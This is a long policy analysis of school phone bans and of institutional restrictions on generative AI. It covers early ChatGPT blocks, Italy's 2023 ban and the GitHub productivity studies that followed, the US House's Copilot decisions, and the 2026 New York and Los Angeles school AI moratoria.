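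The latest American evidence is slightly more favourable. On 17 November 2026 researchers led by Harvard's Center for Education Policy Research published an analysis of 3.3 million students' scores at 4,600 schools. They estimated that strict storage of phones added the equivalent of one or two weeks of learning a year, according to News 12's *Do school phone bans help students learn?* (2026). Thomas Kane, a co-author, said the gains might accumulate. Thomas Dee, who worked on the pouch study, replied that he was not comfortable extrapolating from estimates that were "small, sensitive and based on just a few years". Dee is right not to extrapolate, because nobody has followed these schools long enough to know whether a gain of one week a year grows to ten weeks over a decade or stays at one.

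### New York City's first ban

New York City banned phones in schools long before Florida did, and enforcement depended heavily on whether a school had a metal detector. The district's ban was already in place when Mayor Michael Bloomberg sent mobile scanners to schools in April 2006 to look for weapons. Only 80 of the city's 1,400 schools had permanent detectors. Education Week (2006) reported that the searches turned up 36 weapons and 3,027 phones between April and June.

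Students hid phones from the scanners, in at least one case inside a sandwich roll, and others left them at nearby shops for a small fee, according to the Associated Press' *Ban on cell phones causes uproar* (2006). Parents sued, but in 2008 a state appeals court upheld the ban because the policy was within the education department's power. The court's role, it said, was "not to choose between two legitimate but competing interests", Education Week (2008) reported. The city therefore did not need a state law to ban phones, but it did need a way to enforce the ban.

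Most high schools had no metal detectors. Matthews (2014) described an unofficial rule at those schools that staff ignored any phone they couldn't see. At the 88 buildings that had detectors by then, the scanners detected phones as well as weapons, so students had to leave their phones at home or pay to store them.

Vans parked outside schools each morning and stored students' phones for a dollar a day, a business that appeared to be unique to New York (Education Week, 2012). Alan Canale had been storing phones outside Far Rockaway High School for more than a year when he learned that the city was about to lift the ban, according to *Trucks That Store Cellphones Outside School Will Soon be Out of Business* (Honan, 2015). Storage cost a family about $180 a year, according to an estimate in Government Technology. Schools with metal detectors tended to serve poorer families, so the students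 who had to pay for storage were often those least able to afford it.

Mayor Bill de Blasio gave this unfairness as a main reason for ending the ban in January 2015. The City of New York took phones off its list of banned items and let principals write their own rules. WNYC's *Life After the Ban* (2015) expected little change at most high schools because they had already been ignoring violations.

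Nearly a year after the city lifted its ban, many students at schools with metal detectors were still paying to store their phones, DNAinfo's *Bronx school bans student cellphones* (2016) reported. One student at DeWitt Clinton High School in the Bronx preferred to pay a truck across the street, although the school would hold phones at its front desk. The article also reported that a Bronx school had banned phones in defiance of the mayor's policy. Chalkbeat's *Five years later, NYC schools still struggle with de Blasio's cell phone* (2019) reported that schools had plenty of devices and little guidance, and that the education department did not track which rule each school had chosen. Without those records, nobody could have said whether lifting the ban had helped or harmed students.

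### The state brings it back

In May 2025, New York State brought the ban back with Governor Kathy Hochul's distraction-free schools law, which required every public school to keep students off smartphones from the first bell to the last, starting that September. New York City's old rule had forbidden students to bring a phone into the building, which left them without one on the way to school and home. The new law restricts use during the school day, so students can carry a phone on the bus. It also responds to parents' concerns about reaching their children, which helped end the first ban. The governor's office told schools to address those concerns, according to a release copied on the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

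Educators mostly like the law:

| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| State teachers' union, October 2025 | Educators who took an online poll | 89.7% saw positive changes |
| Governor's office, November 2025 | About 350 school administrators | 92% said the change went smoothly |
| Governor's office, end of the school year | 585 people in various school jobs | 80% saw positive results and 60% saw less bullying |

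The first figure comes from Belmont's *NYSUT members hail early successes of distraction-free schools* (2025), the second from the Finger Lakes Daily News' *Survey Results Show Positive Impact from New York's Distraction-Free Schools Law*, and the third from Orleans Hub's *Governor says cell phone ban at schools has been a success* (2026), a reprint of the governor's press release.

These surveys are weak evidence that the law worked. The respondents chose to answer, and two of the surveys came from the office of the governor who had championed the law. None had a comparison group, and none reported how many students still used their phones. Newsday's editorial *Banning cellphones was a start. Next up* (2026) acknowledged that the governor's survey was not scientific but still said the ban had worked. The most useful result is probably the 92%, because administrators are well placed to know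 whether a rollout was chaotic, though a principal might hesitate to report a chaotic one to the governor's office.

The evidence on compliance is national and less encouraging. In *A year later, what teens tell us about school cellphone bans*, a September 2026 report, Silver, Rapaport and Polikoff found that teenagers' reported phone use at school rose during the 2025-26 school year, though it rose least under the strictest rules. Jean Twenge, a psychologist who favours restrictions, told the Associated Press that in some schools with all-day bans "phones are everywhere". If New York followed the national pattern, a November survey would have measured compliance when it was near its highest.

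### From single schools to 40 states

Schools were banning phones well before 2023. Most American schools had a ban in 2006, according to a school security consultant the Associated Press interviewed, and by 2012 many were dropping their bans or inviting students to use phones for lessons. State governments got involved when bans returned.

Florida passed its ban in 2023. By October 2025, when Figlio and Özek released the first causal study of a statewide ban, 26 states had bans or restrictions. Figlio said that policy "far surpasses the available evidence". In March 2026 Kansas became the 33rd state with a ban, bringing the total to about two-thirds of the states, according to Ballotpedia's *Kansas becomes thirty-third state to enact a K-12 cellphone ban* (2026). By late October 2026, the running tally in *Which States Ban or Restrict Cellphones in Schools?* (Prothero, Langreo and Klein,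 2024) listed at least 40 states and the District of Columbia as requiring districts to restrict phones.

The laws have also grown stricter. In 2025 Florida extended its ban to the whole school day in elementary and middle schools. Georgia's ban began with students up to eighth grade and added high schools in 2026, according to the Education Commission of the States. New Orleans and Virginia, by contrast, loosened their facial recognition bans within two years. Much of the difference is probably that police officers had to enforce a ban on a tool they wanted to use, while teachers were enforcing a ban on something that got in their way. In a 2024 union survey that Figlio and Özek cite, 90% of teachers favoured banning phones in class. Students were the main opponents, and only one in ten backed bans in a 2025 RAND Corporation survey. Many parents had doubts too, and 56% in another survey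 said students should sometimes be able to use phones at school.

A state law offers three things that a school acting alone lacks, though in uneven amounts.

The first is a common rule. When every school in the area limits phones, a parent can't point to a nearby school that doesn't. But in July 2025 only Florida, Louisiana, South Carolina and Utah had a single policy for all their schools (Education Week, 2025). Most other states told districts to write their own within certain limits. Campaigners for phone-free schools gave an A to just two of the 40 states with laws, North Dakota and Rhode Island, which require schools to put phones out of students' reach all day (Coffey, 2026).

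Money has mattered least. New York set aside $13.5 million, and most states provided nothing, according to PBS's *A majority of U.S. states now have laws banning or regulating cellphones*. New York's money comes to about $5 per public school student, while a pouch costs $20 to $25. It would pay for plastic wall caddies, or for pouches at a minority of schools.

Political cover is the hardest benefit of a state law to measure and may be the most valuable. A principal who takes a phone can tell an angry parent that state law requires it. Many New York administrators said that clear communication from the state had eased the change, which is consistent with the law giving them cover. The law also protects the rule when local leadership changes. De Blasio needed only an announcement and a new regulation to end New York City's ban, and a later mayor could end the AI moratorium that the city's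 schools adopted in September 2026 the same way. A mayor who wanted to let students use phones at lunch again would now have to persuade the state legislature.

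## The first ChatGPT bans: school districts, employers and Italy

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within weeks several large American school districts had blocked it. No state law required them to, and they had to decide in the middle of a school year.

The Los Angeles school district "preemptively" blocked ChatGPT on all its networks and devices in December to protect academic honesty while it assessed the risks and benefits, according to Chalkbeat's *New York City schools blocked ChatGPT*. It set no date for finishing the assessment. Seattle's schools also blocked ChatGPT that month, and a spokesman told GeekWire that the district blocked other "cheating tools" too. Baltimore County blocked it on student devices and said it had not created or changed any policy because of ChatGPT. Oakland, California, later blocked it too, according to Mills Rodrigo's *America's Two Largest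 School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (2026).

New York City's block attracted the most attention. The education department confirmed it in early January 2023, citing harm to learning and doubts about the safety and accuracy of ChatGPT's answers, Chalkbeat reported in *NYC education department blocks ChatGPT on school devices, networks*. A spokeswoman told Government Technology that the department had blocked the tool in December, after schools asked it to.

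The New York ban was limited. The department put ChatGPT on its list of restricted websites, alongside YouTube, Netflix and Roblox, and schools could request access to any of them. Like other school filters, the block applied only to the department's own devices and networks.

Other big districts, including Chicago and Philadelphia, left the site open. A researcher could have compared their test scores with New York's, but New York's filter probably had too small an effect to detect, because students could avoid it at home and it lasted less than one school year.

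### Why New York and Los Angeles changed course

New York dropped the block in May 2023. David Banks, the schools chancellor, explained the decision in an essay, *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard*, writing that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked what the technology could do for students and teachers. His department had been talking to technology companies about their products and to teachers who were already using them. At one middle school in Queens, students were asking ChatGPT questions and checking its answers, and teachers were trying it for lesson plans and grading.

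Los Angeles was reconsidering its ban by August. Its superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, said children with unfiltered internet at home were already benefiting from these tools while those who depended on district devices were not, according to PYMNTS's *Educators Rethink ChatGPT's Place in the Classroom*. The district later launched its own AI app, Ed, according to KTVZ's *Why are schools that banned generative AI now embracing it?*.

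Carvalho's argument from equal access is the strongest of the reasons, and it applies to any school filter. But it assumes that the tool helps. If chatbots mostly write students' essays for them, the filter protects students who rely on school laptops, and those with their own devices are worse off. Neither superintendent offered figures on cheating or learning, before or after the block, so the argument rested on a guess about whether chatbots help students learn.

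Schools blocked ChatGPT partly because teachers could not reliably tell whether a machine had written an essay, but a block at school does little about essays written at home.

Some smaller districts went through the same sequence. Walla Walla, in Washington State, banned ChatGPT in February 2023 and later lifted the ban. Keith Ross, the district's technology director, told the Whitman Wire that he was "a little bit red-faced" about having blocked the site.

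In October 2023, after reversing its ban, New York announced an AI Policy Lab to work with a network of about 15 other districts on privacy, lesson planning and students' use of chatbots. Keith Krueger, who runs an association of school technology officials, told Klein (2023), in *180 Degree Turn*, that he had recently asked a group of California superintendents and technology officials about AI policies. Few said they had one, and nearly all said they were considering one. New York had blocked and unblocked ChatGPT before settling most of the questions those decisions raised, which may help explain why it and Los Angeles returned to restrictions in September 2026.

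### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy offers better evidence on what happens when people lose access to a chatbot. At the start of April 2023, its data protection authority blocked ChatGPT nationwide, saying OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models. The authority lifted the block in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns.

Economists call an event like Italy's ChatGPT ban a natural experiment because it changes conditions for one group but not for a similar one, without researchers arranging it. Italian programmers lost ChatGPT through no choice of their own, while programmers in France kept it. Programmers are also easy to study because many store their work on GitHub, a website that time-stamps every change and where a large share of projects are public.

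Two economists at Monash University in Australia published a first analysis while the block was still in force. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, went about it as follows:

1. They took about 1,800 GitHub users in Italy and 6,400 in Austria and France.
2. For each day they recorded whether a user had published a release, which is a finished version of a program that other people can download.
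3. They compared the Monday and Tuesday before the block with the Monday and Tuesday after it, in a difference-in-differences calculation.

Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points in the first two business days, from a base of about 2.4%. The paper's headline figure, a drop in output of around 50%, comes from this estimate. Over the next three business days, the estimated effect was close to zero.

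The 50% estimate is very uncertain. The data included roughly 960 such users in Italy, of whom about 23 would have published a release on an ordinary day, so a 50% fall means about a dozen fewer. The statistical uncertainty ranges from a fall of about 10% to one of about 90%. Broader measures of activity, such as the total number of actions on GitHub, showed no significant change, and neither did users who listed no organisation.

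The economists have since replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covers more than 36,000 users, adds Spain to the comparison group and compares the four working days before the block with the four after it. They found no significant effect on overall output. The one clear loss was a drop of about a third in closed "issues", meaning reported bugs and tasks.

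Less experienced users were about 10% more likely to produce any output on GitHub for two business days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code that took a long time to find and fix. They tested many outcomes, though, which makes some false positives likely. After they corrected for this, the rise in accepted changes was still clearly significant, but the rise in activity and the fall in closed issues were no longer significant at the 5% level. The "less experienced" group is also loosely defined, since it includes everyone who opened an account in 2017 or later.

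The sharp drop and quick recovery in the first paper should probably not count for much, because there was little overall drop in a sample with four times as many users.

### A longer look at the same block

A few days may be too short to see the harm from losing a tool. In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for the eight weeks before Italy blocked ChatGPT, the four weeks of the block and the four weeks afterwards. They measured productivity as the total number of new projects, saved changes and proposed changes, and found that it fell by 6.4% when Italians lost ChatGPT.

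Two other results concern learning. Developers' use of new programming languages fell by 8.4% during the block. Knowledge sharing, measured by reviews, discussions and issue reports, rose by 9.6% once access returned.

The two studies disagree about beginners. Bonabi and colleagues found that having ChatGPT raised productivity most for the least experienced developers, while Kreitmeir and Raschky found that these developers briefly did better without it. Bonabi and colleagues argue that the different time spans may explain this. In the shorter study, beginners' gain from losing ChatGPT was already shrinking by the end of the first week, so it could have turned into a loss over a month. The four-month study is more useful for an institution planning a year-long pause.

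The paper's results on "skill acquisition" are less relevant to schools than the term might suggest. They measure whether a developer used a new programming language, which someone can do by pasting in whatever the chatbot writes. A teacher would want to know what the developer could do afterwards without the chatbot.

### How many Italians got round the block

The block was easy to get around, usually with a VPN (virtual private network), which can make a computer appear to be in another country. Italian websites quickly published instructions. In both versions of their paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky looked at how many people seemed to be trying to get around the block.

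On the first working day of the block, Google searches about VPNs in Italy were 52 points higher than they would otherwise have been, on Google's 0-to-100 index of relative search interest. The rise faded over the next three days and averaged about 21 points for the week. The economists also found that ordinary use of Tor, a network that hides where its users are, barely changed, but use of Tor "bridges", unlisted entry points that are harder for a firewall to recognise, was about 9% higher all week.

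Searches for VPNs may have faded because people gave up, or because they had already installed one. The steady use of Tor bridges fits the second explanation better. However, both measures only show people preparing to get round the block, not how many Italians kept using ChatGPT.

Some use moved to other AI tools without violating the order. GitHub Copilot, which completes lines of code, stayed available, as did the rival chatbots Claude and Bard. Switching to them displaced use in much the same way as evading the order did.

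A rough calculation suggests that evasion among programmers may have been limited. If a third of the developers in the study had been using ChatGPT and all of them lost it, the 6.4% fall in average output would mean a fall of about 19% for each of them. If half of them had kept access through a VPN, the fall for the others would have to be about 38%. Bonabi and colleagues cite a field experiment in which programmers with GitHub Copilot completed about 26% more tasks. Losing a tool that good would cut output by about 21%, which is close to 19% and well below 38%. The one-third is a guess, so this only checks whether the numbers are plausible. Bonabi and colleagues also tested for the use of VPNs and rival tools and concluded that these had not materially changed their results.

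Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many organisations forbid VPNs and Tor on their own devices and networks, so the people who used them probably did so mainly on private machines at home. This matters more for schools and employers, because the Italian order at least applied to those machines, whereas a school's filter does not.

### Samsung and the fear of leaks

Employers blocked chatbots for a different reason, the risk of leaking confidential information. In spring 2023 Korean media reported that employees of Samsung Electronics had put confidential material into ChatGPT. One had pasted in source code to fix a faulty database, and another had uploaded a whole meeting to get the minutes written, according to Fortune (2023). OpenAI said it used what people typed to train its models, so Samsung could not be sure where the code would end up.

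At the end of April Samsung banned generative AI tools in its Device eXperience division, which makes phones and home appliances. *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools* (Kim, 2023) reported that the ban covered only this division, though headlines often described it as company-wide. Samsung told staff they could be fired for breaking the rule, and later clarified that the ban was temporary. Fortune (2023) listed other companies with similar worries. Amazon had warned its staff in January not to upload confidential information, and JPMorgan and Bank of America had reportedly banned ChatGPT.

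Companies worried about leaks could soon buy business versions of chatbots that came with a contractual promise not to train on customers' data. That promise removes most of Samsung's reason for a ban. It does not address New York's stated worry that a chatbot does not build critical thinking, because the paid version writes a student's essay just as well as the free one.

### The US House and Microsoft Copilot

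The US House of Representatives is an example of how quickly a ban based on data security can lead to a purchase, or at least plans for one. In June 2023 it banned the free version of ChatGPT but allowed limited use of the paid one. On 29 March 2024 news broke that it had also forbidden staff to use Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2024), the House's cybersecurity office feared that Copilot would leak data to unapproved cloud services, and the House administration said it would remove and block the program on all House Windows devices.

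The order covered only the commercial version. Five days later the House's chief administrative officer, Catherine Szpindor, told staff that her office planned to review the version Microsoft was making for governments, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Gets Path to Return Copilot to US House Staffers* (2024).

- In September 2025, about 18 months after the ban, the House announced that it would offer staff up to 6,000 Copilot licences for a year, with stronger legal and data protections, according to Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025).
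- By March 2026, House staff could use Copilot, Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude, according to a nonprofit whose review of the rules appeared in The Spokesman-Review's *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*.
- In June 2026 the House released a secure chatbot to all its staff, as the House Chief Administrative Officer's *Semiannual Report* (2026) records.

The House objected to one version of a product for a specific reason and said from the start what it would look at next, so this was not a humiliating retreat. New York's schools, by contrast, had given several reasons for their ban in January 2023, and no product could have resolved their concern about learning.

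### Staff who use unapproved AI anyway

Seattle's city government has never authorised its employees to use ChatGPT, but some used it anyway. Chat logs that the radio station KNKX obtained through public records requests show staff using it mostly to draft emails, presentations and grant applications, according to *Seattle mayor pumps the brakes on the city's AI chatbot adoption* (Sanford, 2026). Seattle had adopted a formal AI policy in 2023, earlier than almost any other American city, so the lack of a policy can't have caused the unauthorised use.

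The logs are strong evidence that it happened, but they don't show how common it was. Like the records of San Francisco's face searches, they contain only what somebody saved and officials handed over.

A survey could estimate how common unapproved use is, but the result depends heavily on the question. Suppose that in an office of 1,000 people, 400 have tried ChatGPT for work at least once, 100 used it last week, and 20 have ever pasted in something confidential. A survey could accurately report 40%, 10% or 2%. Samsung's ban was about confidential material, so an employer with the same worry should ask specifically about pasting it in. The survey should also be anonymous, because it asks people to admit that they broke a rule.

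Sellers have a reason to prefer the 40% figure, and employers who want to buy may also prefer generous estimates. Seattle tested Copilot with 500 employees, and its IT department reported that they saved an average of two and a half hours a week. That average came from 185 users who answered a survey and estimated their own savings. If the most enthusiastic users were the most likely to reply, the average for all 500 would be lower.

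The next mayor, Katie Wilson, took office in January 2026 and paused the plan to give Copilot to the whole city government, though the 500 testers kept it. The city's spokeswoman said the new administration wanted to be sure the work reflected its priorities. *Seattle city employees now allowed to use Microsoft's AI Copilot chatbot* (Sanford, 2026) reports that by early May Wilson had decided to let all employees use it. Copilot came at no extra cost with software the city already had, so continuing the pause would have saved nothing on licences. Several other local governments in Washington State had told their staff to use only Copilot, which is one way to draw them away from tools their employer cannot see.

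### Blocks that outlasted the first wave

It is tempting to conclude that hasty blocks with no review date and no approved alternative collapse as soon as a licensed product appears. That describes part of what happened:

| Who blocked what | Main reason | Approved alternative at the time | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City schools, ChatGPT | Learning, safety and accuracy | None, though schools could request access | Ended in May 2023 |
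| Los Angeles schools, ChatGPT | Academic honesty | None | The district was loosening its policy by August 2023 |
| Seattle schools, ChatGPT | Cheating | None | Still in force in November 2025, beside licensed tools |
| US House, commercial Copilot | Data leaks | Paid ChatGPT, for limited use | A more secure Copilot, from 2025 |
| Denver schools, ChatGPT for students | Safety and privacy | Google Gemini | In force in January 2026 |

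New York doesn't fit the theory well, and the House fits it much better. New York lifted its block before choosing a product to replace ChatGPT, and the reasons Banks gave were mostly about opportunity and fairness.

Seattle's schools never fully reversed their ban. Students there can use MagicSchool, an AI product for education, and staff can also use Copilot, according to Seattle Public Schools' *AI Tools*. The district was still blocking the public versions of ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2025, according to Citizen Portal's *District outlines AI literacy pilots and student-facing safeguards* (2025), an automated summary of a board meeting that may contain mistakes. The district first blocked ChatGPT to stop cheating, but by then the block served to steer students to its chosen supplier.

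Denver reached the same arrangement in one step. In January 2026 the district was blocking ChatGPT for students, and its chief information officer, Charles (2026), told the community that a committee would soon discuss blocking it for staff too. He named Gemini as the approved tool because it followed the district's safety and privacy rules.

An approved alternative probably makes a block last longer. Teachers who want a chatbot have one, and Carvalho's objection is much weaker when students who depend on school laptops can use an AI tool too. But blocks like Seattle's and Denver's restrict a particular brand and still let students use generative AI. If the worry is that students will let a machine do their thinking, the approved product needs the same scrutiny as the blocked one. MagicSchool says it complies with federal student privacy laws and moderates what students see, GeekWire reported,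 but neither is evidence of how the product affects learning.

Seattle's school board seems to have noticed the gap. According to the meeting summary, directors wanted independent research as well as the companies' own claims, and one warned of undue industry influence. They asked staff for measures of learning, teachers' workload and academic dishonesty before the tools spread further. The district could have started measuring all three when it blocked ChatGPT almost three years earlier.

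## New York and Los Angeles: the school AI moratoria of 2026

New York and Los Angeles both blocked ChatGPT in the winter of 2022-23, and both reversed the decision within a year. On 2 September 2026 they were restricting AI again, this time with rules that covered generative AI in general rather than one website.

### From guidance to moratorium in six months

In March 2026 New York's education department published fairly permissive traffic-light guidance on AI. It accepted uses including brainstorming, organising, refining communications and translation. Mashable reported that the guidance did not settle whether students could use personal chatbots or how much AI could help with homework. The department argued at the time that students were "already encountering AI beyond school walls" and needed to learn to handle it.

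Hidalgo, writing for the civic technology group BetaNYC, says the March guidance "restricted nothing", which seems largely right for students but is a little too harsh overall. Kamar Samuels, the schools chancellor, said in September that the rules for teachers had not changed since March, and they already barred teachers from grading with AI, according to the transcript *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026).

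Parents organised against the guidance and asked for a two-year moratorium. One of them, Kelly Clancy, founded Parents for AI Caution in Educational Spaces. Lincoln Restler, a council member from Brooklyn, said he had received dozens of complaints in the past year from parents whose children were learning to read by talking to an AI program. He said their school's teachers and principal had not wanted the program either. A majority of the City Council endorsed a pause.

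Over the summer the department froze all new education purchases for nearly two months while officials wrote the policy. As a customer, it could stop buying without deciding what should happen in classrooms. The freeze did not affect software that schools already had.

Mayor Zohran Mamdani and Samuels announced the moratorium eight days before the start of the school year. When a reporter asked how the city had moved from the March guidance to a moratorium, Mamdani replied that the guidance had been meant to begin a conversation. Even if that is true, the city would probably have reached a different policy without the parents' campaign. The campaign may also help the moratorium last, because organised parents would notice if the city quietly let it lapse. The department dropped its 2023 block on ChatGPT, which had no such campaign behind it, within months.

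### What New York's rule forbids

New York City Public Schools states the main rule on its policy page: "Software that uses student-facing generative AI is not permitted in grades 2K–8." Those grades run from the city's programme for two-year-olds to eighth grade, when most students are 13 or 14. The rule applies for the 2026-27 school year and covers nearly 600,000 students, about two-thirds of the system, according to *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026).

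That sentence forbids a kind of software. It does not prohibit students from submitting a paragraph that a chatbot wrote on the family computer, or teachers from handing out a worksheet that a chatbot wrote. Of the four things a rule can forbid, New York's covers buying and using the tool in school, but mostly not the tool's output.

The city also banned companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, in every grade. Hidalgo calls this the widest and least discussed part of the policy. He adds that the city blocks ChatGPT, Claude and similar services in every grade. The companion ban appears in the mayor's announcement but not on the district's policy page for families, an odd omission for a rule that covers all students.

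High schools may use generative AI for three purposes. Every student must take two 45-minute lessons a year on how AI works, its biases and its appropriate uses. Students in career and technical courses may use the AI tools that those careers require, under a teacher's supervision. And up to 50,000 students, roughly 17% of those in high school, may take part in one of five pilots:

| Tool | Subject | What students do with it | Time per student |
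|---|---|---|---|
| Quill | English | Read closely and support claims with evidence | 15 minutes a week |
| Edia | Maths | Get step-by-step coaching and explain their reasoning | 20 minutes a week, never as homework |
| Brisk Teaching | Any | Practise with texts or videos that the teacher chose | 20 to 40 minutes a week |
| Playlab | Several | Use apps built for one assignment and check the output for bias | 45 minutes a week, two assignments a term |
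| Intel AI-Ready Schools | Several | Develop AI solutions to problems in their community | One period a week for a semester |

These are small amounts of time. A student who used Quill every week of a 36-week school year would spend nine hours on it. Enrollment may also fall short of the 50,000-student cap, because each high school can enter at most five classes. At 30 students per class, more than 330 schools would have to enter five classes each to reach it.

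Mamdani stressed that none of the five programs is a chatbot. That distinction is weaker than it seems, because Edia coaches students through maths problems and the city forbids generative tutors in eighth grade. Ninth graders may use a tool that eighth graders may not because of their age and an official review, even though the technology can be the same.

The exemptions are mostly about access. Students with disabilities keep any assistive technology listed in their legal support plans, which the district must provide regardless of its AI policy. Ailish Brady, the mayor's education adviser, gave the example of eye-tracking software that lets students with severe cerebral palsy type. Students learning English keep the translation tools they need, including an app the department built.

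The rules are less clear on computer-based reading and maths tests. Chalkbeat listed them as exceptions to the AI ban, but the district's page lists them as exceptions to the screen-time limits that the city introduced on the same day. Those limits rule out individual screens before third grade and recommend at most half an hour a day up to fifth grade and 45 minutes in middle school. If a test contained generative AI, a principal would have to guess which exception applied.

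Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons, translate materials and draft messages, but not to grade, monitor behaviour, or decide on a student's placement, promotion or graduation. Only qualified staff may write special education documents or counsel students. The grading rule, "AI may not be used for grading", doesn't specify who does the grading, so it probably also covers the first section's example of a publisher that scored essays with AI and sent back a spreadsheet.

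### Los Angeles: a moratorium the school board had not heard of

On 1 September, the day before the announcement in New York, LAist's *How will LAUSD students use AI?* still described the Los Angeles policy as allowing students aged 13 and over to use approved AI tools. Students first had to complete lessons in digital citizenship and review the district's policy on responsible use.

The next day, a Los Angeles school board committee on AI held its first meeting. The district's chief academic officer and its head of technology told members that generative AI was unavailable to all students on district devices until further notice. *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026) reports that board member Kelly Gonez said she had thought the previous year's policy was still in force. Parents who had come to demand a moratorium learned, hours after the news from New York, that Los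 Angeles already had one.

Senior administrators imposed the moratorium on their own authority. They considered it to be in the spirit of the board's unanimous vote in June to limit students' screen time. Software now blocks generative AI tools on students' laptops and tablets, according to LAist's *LAUSD students barred from AI use in a surprise to school board* (2026). Because a filter works even if nobody knows about it, a district-wide rule could take effect without the board noticing.

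| | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Grades | 2-K to 8, with limited use in grades 9 to 12 | All |
| Students covered | Nearly 600,000 | The whole district, more than 376,000 |
| Who decided | The mayor and chancellor, after public consultation | Senior administrators, without a board vote |
| Length | The 2026-27 school year, which the city may extend | The 2026-27 school year |
| Main method | Switching off AI features, dropping products and reviewing purchases | Blocking software on district devices |
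| Pilots | Five, for up to 50,000 high school students | None reported |
| Teachers | May plan with AI but not grade | May use AI on district devices |
| Review | A coalition's report in April 2027 | A committee's recommendations by the end of the school year |

The Los Angeles rule is broader and simpler than New York's, and a filter that treats every student alike is easier to run than a system of grades, pilots and exceptions. But its authority is weaker because administrators imposed it without a board vote and can presumably lift it the same way. Neither Gonez nor her colleague Nick Melvoin objected to the moratorium, though Melvoin said he was uncomfortable that such a large step had not come from the board.

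The review is more closely tied to the board. A district spokesperson told K-12 Dive that the committee has to share its recommendations with the board by the end of the school year. Three of the board's seven members sit on the committee. The board will therefore have to take some position on a rule it never adopted.

### Switching AI off in 38 products

New York's schools already used many products with AI in them. Mamdani said the city would discontinue or disable AI in "more than 38" programs, and later in the same press conference spoke of "more than 30" and "close to 40". Chalkbeat's figure is 38 citywide contracts. Officials did not name the products that day, though the mayor promised that the specifics would go out. For each product, the process seems to be:

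1. Officials decide whether the product contains student-facing generative AI.
2. If it does, they find out whether the AI can be turned off separately.
3. If it can, the school keeps the rest of the product. If it can't, the school loses the whole product.
4. Somebody confirms that the AI is really gone.

The city has not explained how it carries out the fourth step, and even the first is open to dispute. Brady said that AI in products from the publisher HMH would be turned off. An HMH spokesperson told Chalkbeat that its elementary reading programme, the most popular of the three that the city requires schools to choose from, contains no student-facing AI. If that is true, there was nothing to disable in that programme, and the count of 38 overstates what changed. Brady also named Amira, an AI reading tutor used in 222 of the city's roughly 1,600 schools. Amira's spokesperson said the company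 had asked the department what the policy meant for it.

Software reaches classrooms either through the 38 contracts or through small purchases that principals make directly from sellers. The department let principals buy software again on 2 September, but requests under $25,000 now go through an extra review by its technology, legal and contracts teams. A deputy chancellor warned principals that the reviews would "take some time". If, to use invented numbers, each of 1,600 schools made two such requests a year and each review took one working day, the reviews would take 3,200 working days a year, or the full-time work of about 14 people.

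Neither route covers a cheap program that a principal bought two years ago, because it isn't a citywide contract or a new purchase. The city has promised to review every technology tool its schools use, which should eventually cover such programs, but until then the principal has to recognise the problem. The same is true of free tools.

Mamdani also said the purchasing process would check whether tools benefit students, but the city's existing review can't yet do that. According to the district's policy page, the review currently covers data privacy and security, and the district is "committed to building" the capacity to assess bias, equity and whether a tool improves teaching. For now, a product that protects students' data can pass whether or not it helps them learn.

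### Gemini and the summaries in Google Search

Google's products are the hardest to exclude because the company supplies the laptops, the classroom software and the search engine. City officials said the school system has 1.3 million Chromebooks, about 500,000 of them assigned to students and 800,000 kept in schools (Gould, 2026, *NYC schools' standoff with Google over AI raises prospect of no search*).

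Google's chatbot Gemini was relatively easy to block. Administrators can turn it off at any time, according to Google's statements in Education Week (2026). By early November New York had disabled it on the Chromebooks issued to students. The city had also disabled AI Mode, a version of Google Search that works like a chatbot.

AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of ordinary Google search results, continued to appear, and the city could only ask Google to remove them. Read literally, the rule against software that uses student-facing generative AI bans Google Search itself in elementary and middle schools while the summaries remain. The most widespread breach of the moratorium in its first two months was therefore probably the use of Google Search in the city's own schools.

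The breach matters because the summaries can do schoolwork. Common Sense Media's *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools* reported that the AI features in Google Search completed all 180 homework assignments that the group tested, and rated the features an "Unacceptable Risk". The test did not measure how often students use the features this way. Still, if a district disabled Gemini but left the summaries on, students could get much of the same homework help from a Google search.

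Common Sense Media also wrote that nobody, including school administrators, could turn off the AI in Google Search. But by late November, Los Angeles had disabled the search engine's AI summaries on school devices, according to ABC News.

New York may not be able to keep this arrangement. ABC News' *Google will cut off search access for students* (2026) reported that on 3 November Google announced it would turn off Gemini and Search for school accounts until administrators turned them on, and that a school that rejected AI would lose Search too. Google later explained that schools could turn on each service separately, so a school can have Search without Gemini, but not without the AI built into Search. The company plans to make the change early in 2027, in the middle of both moratoria. New York would have to amend its rule, give up Google Search in the lower grades, or persuade Google to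 change its plan. Yu's *How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?* (2026) reported that Los Angeles, which faces a similar choice, was reviewing the announcement on 10 November.

### No penalty and no baseline

Reporters at the press conference asked how the city would enforce the rule for students and for teachers. Mamdani named no punishment for either. He said that he trusted principals, superintendents and teachers to follow the policy, and that central staff would check new purchases.

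Michael Mulgrew, president of the United Federation of Teachers, the city's teachers' union, worried that schools or individual educators would have to "figure out after the fact" whether what they were using was allowed. He has a point about timing. The city announced the rule in the week before school opened, without a public list of affected products, so a teacher who had planned September lessons around a product could not look up whether the rule covered it.

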